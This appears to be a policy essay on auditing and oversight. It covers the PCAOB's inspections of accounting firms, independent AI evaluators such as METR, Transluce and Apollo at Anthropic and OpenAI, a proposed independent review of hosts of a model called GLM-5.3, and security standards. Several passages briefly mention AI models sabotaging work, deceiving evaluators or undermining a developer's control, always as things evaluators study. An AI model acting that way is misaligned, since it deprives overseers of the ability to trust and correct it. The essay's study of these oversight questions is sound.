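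In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects firms, publishes reports and can fine firms or cancel their registration. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the PCAOB moved against the registrations of 97 firms in November 2026, its largest action of this kind. Listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so its income doesn't depend on pleasing auditors.

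The act changed the relationship between auditor and client much less than Gujarat's reform did. It restricted auditors' consulting for their audit clients and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

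The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind them. Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. An audit would have this kind of deficiency if the auditor accepted a retailer's figure for unsold goods without checking any of them, even if the figure later proved correct. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Otherwise it publishes them, as it did with one firm's report in March (PCAOB, 2026).

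Inspections, like Gujarat's back-checks, need to be a surprise. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and the firm reworked some of the files before the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and cheating on its internal exams.

### Whether inspection improves audits

In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux used differences between countries to study the effect of inspection. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. Auditors who were open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their profits less. The two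 groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that inspection helps, although countries that refused access may also have changed in other ways.

Registration and inspection also seem to have driven out some poor auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that these firms had generally done worse work than those that stayed.

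The PCAOB's published results are harder to interpret. The table shows the share of inspected audits at the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) that had a Part I.A deficiency. It is based on Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and, for 2025, Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

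| Year of inspection | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms do much worse. In 2025 inspectors found these deficiencies in 34 per cent of the BDO audits they examined and 33 per cent of Grant Thornton's. Across all firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39 per cent in 2024, down from 46 per cent the year before. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how often an ordinary audit is deficient.

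The latest fall in deficiency rates may not reflect better audits. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, points out in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. Inspectors examined 64 EY audits in 2025, and Kramer puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 6,000. That calculation doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one.

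Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's members removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits that this is speculative. A firm has 30 days to object to a draft report and can later ask the SEC to review the final version, and both steps are secret. The Big Four's 2025 reports all carried the same date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were ready on 21 May, PwC's on 12 June and EY's on 22 July, which could mean that objections took time to resolve. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and the public doesn't know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

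Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* quotes a statement in which EY credits its own reforms. Inspectors are also still finding plenty of faults at BDO and Grant Thornton, though those firms may have less political influence. A back-check could help settle the matter. A separate team could re-examine a random sample of the same audits without knowing the original verdicts, then compare its findings with both the drafts and the published reports.

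### The PCAOB's position in 2026

The PCAOB has also come under heavy political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and that the PCAOB's budget was cut by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represented investors.

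The new leadership has retreated only in some areas. It has acted against the 97 firms and wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Most of the 97 are presumably small, since only six firms are large enough for yearly inspections. An overseer can be strict with small firms and lenient with powerful ones, so counting penalties doesn't answer Kramer's question.

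The SEC gained some of its power over the PCAOB from a 2010 Supreme Court case, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. A small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised joined the lawsuit against it. The Court ruled by five votes to four that PCAOB members had too much protection from dismissal, because the SEC could remove them only for good cause and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The ruling let the SEC dismiss PCAOB members at will. This made the PCAOB more accountable to elected politicians, but also easier for them to weaken.

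### The regress of overseers

Z.ai's review needs a check because Z.ai gains or loses from the result. An outside auditor could check it, but the auditor wants to keep its clients, so somebody should inspect the auditor. The inspector may hope for a job at an audit firm or fear a budget cut, so somebody should watch the inspector too. If a review deserves trust only after a trustworthy body has checked it, the chain never ends and no review deserves trust.

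A check can be useful without being perfect, so this argument is too strong. Suppose an auditor would lose 150,000 rupees in future profit if a back-check exposed a false report. With a one-in-five chance of a back-check, lying costs the auditor 30,000 rupees on average, so a plant has to offer a bribe larger than 30,000. If half the back-checkers are corrupt, the expected cost is still 15,000, and a plant that could clean up its emissions for 10,000 would spend less by doing so than by bribing the auditor. Nobody in this example has to be incorruptible, and a third layer of inspectors might cost more than it was worth.

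The layers need to fail for different reasons. If the same plant can bribe both the auditor and the back-checker, or if former colleagues of people at the inspected firm make the decisions at two successive levels, the extra layer adds little. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over more than two years.

Another way to shorten the chain is to give the inspector a problem with a known answer. The economist David Rahman proposed in 2012 that an employer should sometimes secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. For a security review, somebody could plant a weakness in a test system. Whoever marks the result would need little expertise or discretion, because the answer is already known. This would catch a careless reviewer, but a reviewer that knew whose system it was examining could still treat a particular rival unfairly.

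A common reply to the regress is that the chain can end in courts and legislatures. Judges don't sell audits, most of their hearings are public, and voters can replace legislators. Gujarat's history partly supports this. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never used them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). But the court could not make the regulator competent, and twelve years later CAG, which reports to the legislature, still found audits with missing and mismatched data. The state government replied that it would consider publishing the audits.

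Courts and legislatures also can't correct what they don't know about. American law keeps disputes over PCAOB inspections confidential, so an investor who suspects that somebody removed a finding has little evidence to show a judge. Kramer thinks Congress could probably obtain the records, but no court has ruled on the point. If the law were changed to make the PCAOB publish each finding it removed, with its reasons, investors and journalists could do some of the checking without another layer of officials.

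Z.ai and Amazon face a further difficulty because they do not share a legislature or court system. China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years and gave them full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Amazon can't make a comparable threat to get an outside inspector into Z.ai's review, though it could refuse to sell GLM-5.3 without one.

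## Independent audits of AI companies

Z.ai and Amazon could agree on an outside inspector without waiting for a court or legislature to impose one. Some people now examine AI companies professionally, and the leading American developers have begun giving them access to confidential material.

### AI auditors in 2022

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) carried out the first broad survey of AI auditing, *Who Audits the Auditors?* They identified 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did related work, interviewed leading practitioners and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, so the findings about auditors come from a small sample. Many of these audits tested for bias in software that makes decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview.

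Seven per cent of the auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. Of the 43 who described what they lacked, 28 had no commitment from the audited company to fix problems by a set date, and 16 couldn't publish a report. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made. Many companies refused to be audited. Several interviewees said that some companies' lawyers preferred not to test their software for discrimination, so that the company could say it hadn't known.

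Costanza-Chock and colleagues call an audit third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the company. They mention pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants and advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had helped write up. An auditor that AWS hired to examine its hosting service would be second-party by their definition, but could still be third-party under the ISO categories, which count certification firms as third-party. A host's claim to have passed a "third-party audit" therefore doesn't show who paid for it.

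"Who Audits the Auditors?" recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of the main findings. It also recommended that companies tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, that auditors consider reports of real harm and consult those most at risk, and that auditors themselves be evaluated and perhaps accredited. Almost all respondents to the paper's survey supported compulsory audits, but they ranked accreditation near the bottom of 13 possible reforms.

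Since then the field has gained funding and some common rules, and much of its work has shifted to the companies that train the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result.

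Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

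### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, in which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Some of them work for METR and other evaluators that would get more business if developers adopted the plan, though they also know better than most people what an evaluator needs. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote such audits shortly before the paper came out (Fortune, 2026).

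The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its best-known model, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, a host might monitor its public service well but run a private copy of GLM-5.3 for one large customer with the filters switched off. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss the riskier private copy.

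No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels that tell readers how much to rely on the result.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with its filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides or misstates | $300,000–$600,000 |
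| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems, decision records, past incidents, and staff in different departments | Problems outside the sample, and careful concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Any model, process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including the chips, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

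They recommend the first level for all developers of highly capable models and want the leading ones to reach the second soon. In January 2026 they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026 and the third perhaps in early 2027. They call the cost figures loose estimates.

The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. A lead auditor may not own shares in the company, and other team members must disclose any they hold. People who move between an auditor and a developer must wait before working on that developer's audits. An audit firm should not sell consulting to its audit clients or get too much of its income from any one of them. In other fields the limit is often 10 or 15 per cent of yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for AI because there are so few clients.

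They also want auditors to stop depending on audited companies for their fees, and suggest that insurers or an industry levy could fund audits instead. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is too little evidence. But they would let the audited company pay at the first two levels, where most audits will take place for now, so the auditor would still have a reason to please the company.

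### METR at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, with increasing access. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of a report on sabotage by Claude models as one of the first audits at the lowest level. METR saw confidential material, including an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the company's argument. METR therefore had to take Anthropic's word for some important facts, and it couldn't publish the answers. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and described the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026).

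On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to study the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. METR relies mainly on donations and has traditionally accepted free computing from developers but no fees for evaluations. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that helps clients adopt Claude and so has more to lose than METR if it displeases Anthropic.

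METR published two reports three weeks later. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

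In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is better evidence of METR's independence than a favourable verdict would have been.

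### Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside researchers "employee level" access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access appears much more restricted than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached the same conclusion, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

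Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its assessment at OpenAI in unusual detail before starting work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, from early December, examining the company's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. The team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI provides computers and workspace but pays no fee.

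Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters more, because a developer's strongest models are often not yet released. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete findings and can hear disputes about access or redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation under review.

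Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment at OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control of them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

Several auditors in the 2022 survey complained that they couldn't publish anything. Evaluators can now usually publish their conclusions and describe the restrictions on them, but developers still choose evaluators and decide how much they can see.

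### Objections to outside auditors

Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If every developer asked for an audit at the highest level, there would be too few auditors. But reviewing a host requires different skills. Many firms already inspect data centres, test networks and issue security certificates. They would need help mainly with detecting the misuse of AI models, and could hire a specialist for that.

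Companies also worry about their secrets, especially if an auditor works for several competitors. Auditors can also be attacked. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies considering a merger have a similar problem, since they need to examine each other's business while still competing. They often use a "clean team", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give their employer an advantage. The team can also work on the audited company's premises and computers, so that no documents leave the building.

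In August 2026, AVERI and Google used a secure enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without AVERI revealing its questions or Google revealing the model's weights. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the owner can't read. The hardware proved which program was running inside, so both sides could approve it before sending in their encrypted material. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test in the same way with its own questions. The method works well for a fixed list of questions, but it can't be used to interview a security manager or find out why staff failed to respond during an attack.

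Evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear cases in other fields where auditors were compromised because the audited company had selected or paid them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be an effective check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

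METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which partly answers what Gyges wrote in September. Anthropic would also find it embarrassing to remove an evaluator after promising access so publicly. But METR still can't make Anthropic let it stay, and an evaluator that fears losing access might soften a finding without being asked. A right of access that the audited company can't cancel would be much safer.

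Even an honest auditor with full access may not know what to test. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The public may also mistake a narrow result for a general guarantee. In one of the sample conclusions Brundage and colleagues give for the lowest level, auditors found "no evidence" after three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A headline could easily shorten that to "auditors say the system is safe".

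A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a host catches nearly all attacks. A host that normally misses 6 per cent of simulated attacks would still catch all 50 in a test about once in 22 tries (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). Catching all 50 therefore rules out only miss rates of 6 per cent or more, with roughly 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent at the same confidence, the auditor would need a perfect score on about 300 attacks. Neither result would be strong evidence about types of attack that the auditor hadn't tried.

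These are good reasons to publish an audit's limits alongside its conclusion and to set an expiry date for the certificate. They are weaker reasons to prefer Z.ai's own review, because Z.ai would have to use the same immature tests. Auditors should also find a host easier to assess than a new model, because they choose the simulated attacks and so know exactly which requests the host should have caught.

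### An independent review for GLM-5.3

Z.ai could replace its review with an independent one without changing the licence. The clause lets Z.ai choose the review method, so it could announce that any host with a certificate from an independent auditor has passed.

Z.ai and the large hosts would first choose a neutral administrator, perhaps an arbitration centre in Singapore, to appoint auditors. Each year the administrator would draw up a list of audit firms, and Z.ai and the hosts could object to any with a conflict of interest. When a host applied, the administrator would exclude firms that had recently worked for that host, then choose one of the remaining firms at random. The auditor's contract would be with the administrator, so neither the host nor Z.ai could dismiss the auditor.

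The host would pay the administrator a fixed fee before learning which firm it had been randomly assigned. A fee of $600,000, the top of the estimate for the lowest level of review, would be 0.006 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just above the licence's $10 billion threshold. For a host with sales of $20 million it would be 3 per cent, which is a fair reason to keep exempting small hosts. Part of the fee would pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. Gujarat's pollution audits became much more accurate under a similar combination of random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks.

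If Z.ai wanted tests beyond the published criteria, it would have to pay for them and apply them to every host, including its own service. That would discourage it from demanding tests it didn't need.

The host would first list every way customers can use GLM-5.3, including private copies and fine-tuned versions. It would also hand over its current security certificates, so the auditor wouldn't have to inspect the data centres again. The auditor would spend most of its time on misuse. It would send simulated attacks from ordinary customer accounts without telling the host which accounts were its own. The host would have to agree to this in writing beforehand, because the attacks would otherwise break its terms of service.

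The auditor would also visit the host's offices to examine past incidents. It might review 40 accounts that the host had suspended, checking how long each suspension took, and 40 that the host had left open despite complaints from customers or outsiders. The records would stay on the host's computers.

The audit could take about eight weeks: one to agree on the scope, five to run the tests, and two for the host to correct factual errors and the auditor to write its verdict. Z.ai releases models so often that hosts would always be behind if each model needed a new review. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing parts of a company once or twice a year and fast-changing ones continuously or after specific events. A host's certificate could therefore last a year and cover new GLM models from the day of release. The auditor would return sooner if a new model was much better at hacking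 than the last one, or if the host changed its filters.

The administrator would publish the name of each host that passed, the services covered, the level of assurance and the expiry date. Z.ai would receive only this information, except that the auditor could warn it about a fault found in the model's own files. Z.ai would not see a host's customers, prices, spare capacity or network plans, or know that a host had applied until the host passed.

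This would also reduce the difficulty with the US Entity List, because an American firm could examine an American host and Z.ai would see only the published certificate. Lawyers would still have to check whether the firm could take part in a scheme that benefits Z.ai. A Chinese firm would probably have to audit Alibaba, because Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad. The two firms might not be equally strict. The administrator could test this by planting weaknesses in a mock hosting service, having both firms examine it, and comparing how many each found.

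**Appeals.** A host that failed would receive the reasons and the results of each test. It could fix the problem and ask the auditor to repeat only that part of the audit, or appeal to three experts chosen by the administrator, none of whom worked for Z.ai, a host or the original auditor. The experts would see the whole file and have 30 days to decide.

Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and a host catches 41 of 50 simulated attacks, or 82 per cent. The host argues that six of the nine it missed were not attacks, because the auditor sent them from an account registered to a security firm with written permission to test the target. If the panel agrees, the host has caught 41 of 44, or 93 per cent, and passes. Z.ai might have reached the same conclusion, but the present clause does not require it to show the host the results or hear the host's argument.

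Z.ai could also appeal against a pass if it had evidence that the auditor had missed something. The host could keep selling the model during the appeal unless the panel saw an immediate danger. Without this rule, Z.ai could use appeals to delay competitors, much as it can now use the review itself. The administrator would publish the average waiting time and the number of verdicts that the panel or the second audit firm had contradicted, so that hosts could tell whether the scheme was working.

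Z.ai has an obvious reason to reject this design, which would remove its power to delay a large host until the host agreed to share revenue. Z.ai could still ask for a share of revenue in its licence, as Moonshot does, but it would have to do so openly, and a host could negotiate the price without worrying that a disagreement would affect its security verdict.

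## Public security standards for companies that host models

An independent auditor would need criteria for judging hosts. Public security standards already exist, and the largest cloud companies pay auditors every year to check whether they meet several of them. Z.ai could accept the results of those audits for much of its review. But none of the main standards properly covers customers who use a model to attack other people's systems, so somebody would have to write criteria for that.

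### ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how companies manage information security. A company lists what could go wrong, such as a thief copying customers' files, and decides how to reduce each risk. It compares its measures with the standard's list of 93 controls, from locks on server rooms to backups, and has to justify leaving any out. Auditors then check whether the company follows its own plan.

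SOC 2 is an American scheme based on criteria from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing. In the more demanding version, Type II, an accounting firm tests whether the company's controls worked over several months. The firm might check 25 former employees and find that two could still log in. The report would list that failure, so a reader learns more from it than from a certificate. Because the reports include such details, companies usually show them only to people who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a host would be reluctant to give one to a competitor.

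ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, it requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. It leaves the details to each company. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

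| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Management of information security | Controls that protect customers' data and the service | Management of AI |
| Who examines the company | A certification body | An accounting firm | A certification body |
| Who checks the examiner | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards and other accounting firms | A national accreditation body |
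| Result | A certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks | A detailed, confidential report | A certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks |
| Held by AWS, Google and Microsoft? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for parts of their business |

### Who accredits the certifiers

ISO writes standards, but private certification bodies inspect companies and issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies check whether those certifiers are competent and impartial. AWS, for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, the firm whose chief executive criticised the White House's audit agreement. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains that the American accreditation body ANAB accredited Schellman, and that ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum. The forum's members assess one another and recognise one another's accreditations. China's national accreditation body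 has also taken part, so Alibaba would not need an American certifier.

A certification firm needs separate accreditation for each standard. Linford & Company tells customers in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that ANAB has accredited it for ISO/IEC 27001 but not for 42001. Any 42001 certificate it issued now would be unaccredited, though the firm might do both jobs well. A licence that required only "an ISO certificate" would allow either an accredited or an unaccredited one.

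Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is still new. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, before the standard for 42001 certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025. BSI (2025) says that in November 2025 it became the first 42001 certifier accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation body.

No accreditation body oversees the firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms review one another's work instead, as they did for listed companies' audits before Enron collapsed. The PCAOB now inspects those audits, but it doesn't inspect SOC 2 reports. The auditors who issue ISO certificates are therefore better supervised, though a SOC 2 report contains more evidence.

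Readers also need to check which services a certificate covers. AWS's first ISO 42001 certificate covered Bedrock and three other services, and its first yearly check, in November 2025, produced no findings. That result is useful evidence about Bedrock, but readers could learn little from it about a new AWS product that the certificate didn't cover.

### Criminals as customers

SOC 2 mainly protects a host's customers, rather than outsiders whom those customers might harm. For example, a ransomware gang could open an account under a false company name and use it while attacking a hospital that has no relationship with the host. The host could still get an excellent SOC 2 report if it encrypted the gang's files, kept its prompts confidential and provided uninterrupted service.

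ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar gap. It requires logs and a plan for security incidents, but a company normally designs these to protect its own systems and information. An auditor might confirm that the host could trace an intruder in its own network without checking whether it could trace a customer who used GLM-5.3 to break into someone else's network.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a better fit, because a host could decide that misuse was one of its main AI risks and adopt strict checks on customers, which the auditor would then examine. But another host could treat misuse as a minor risk, do much less and still get the same certificate, so Z.ai couldn't use the certificate to tell the two hosts apart.

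The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the quality management rules in the EU's AI Act, partly because of how it treats risk. ISO's management standards generally define risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A host might lose very little money when a customer attacks a stranger, so a review of hosts needs to use the Act's broader meaning.

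A standard for misuse would therefore need specific requirements for vetting customers, detecting attacks and preserving the model's safeguards. These requirements should specify results as well as procedures. If a standard only requires a process for reviewing suspicious accounts, a host can comply by writing a policy and never using it. An auditor could more easily test a requirement to suspend an account within four hours of a credible report.

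### NIST's unfinished guidance

The closest official guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It is mainly for developers and has an appendix on cyber misuse. One of its objectives is to monitor and respond to misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, praised the five practices under that objective in comments published under the same title. A host could use these practices as a checklist, but a certifier would struggle to certify hosts against them because they are general advice with no pass mark.

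NIST still described the guide as a draft in January 2026. It had considered matching the guide's practices to its catalogue of security controls, which would have made the practices easier to audit. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists that work as "resources pending".

The overlays are selections from the same catalogue, adapted to particular kinds of AI system. NIST circulated an outline of one in January 2026. It next updated the project's page on 20 October, when it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order had told government agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

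A third project, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, was also a draft in January. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. Its main purpose is to help organisations defend themselves, so a hospital could use it to prepare for attacks by criminals who use GLM-5.3. But a company that hosts the model also needs to find the criminals among its customers.

Europe's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, focuses on attacks against the AI system. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists examples such as corrupting the training data or writing inputs that cause the model to make a mistake. Some prompts that bypass a model's safeguards might count as such attacks, but a customer who asks GLM-5.3 for an attack and gets one has not attacked the model.

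Developers have made more progress on customer vetting than standards bodies have. Anthropic's public list of evidence for its Cyber Verification Program is specific enough that applicants can prepare for it. The list would be a reasonable starting point for a common rule, as long as Anthropic, which competes with both Z.ai and the hosts, didn't write the final version alone.

### The EU's delayed standards

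The EU's AI Act suggests that could take a long time. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff, and leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission requests these from private standards organisations and reviews the results. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

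In May 2023 the Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

Part of the difficulty was agreeing on what to write. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that choosing the projects and their scope had strained the committees' ability to make decisions. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules.

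CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The organisations could also skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

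The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the request. If Z.ai kept releasing major models 59 days apart, it would release about 20 in that time.

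The other standards were still unfinished in October. The draft on cybersecurity went to public consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. Those rules will apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

Even the complete set of standards wouldn't solve Z.ai's problem, because they cover high-risk uses of AI and GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

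The European Commission's October 2026 proposal would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A standard for hosts could be much shorter than the AI Act's and might take less time, but Z.ai would still need something to use until then.

### Who writes the standards

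National standards bodies appoint the experts who write European standards. A company can join the body in each country where it has a branch, usually for a fee, which lets it send several experts to the same committee. The experts draft the text in working groups and then open it to public comment. Germany's consultation on the cybersecurity draft ran for two months, until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The national bodies normally have the final vote.

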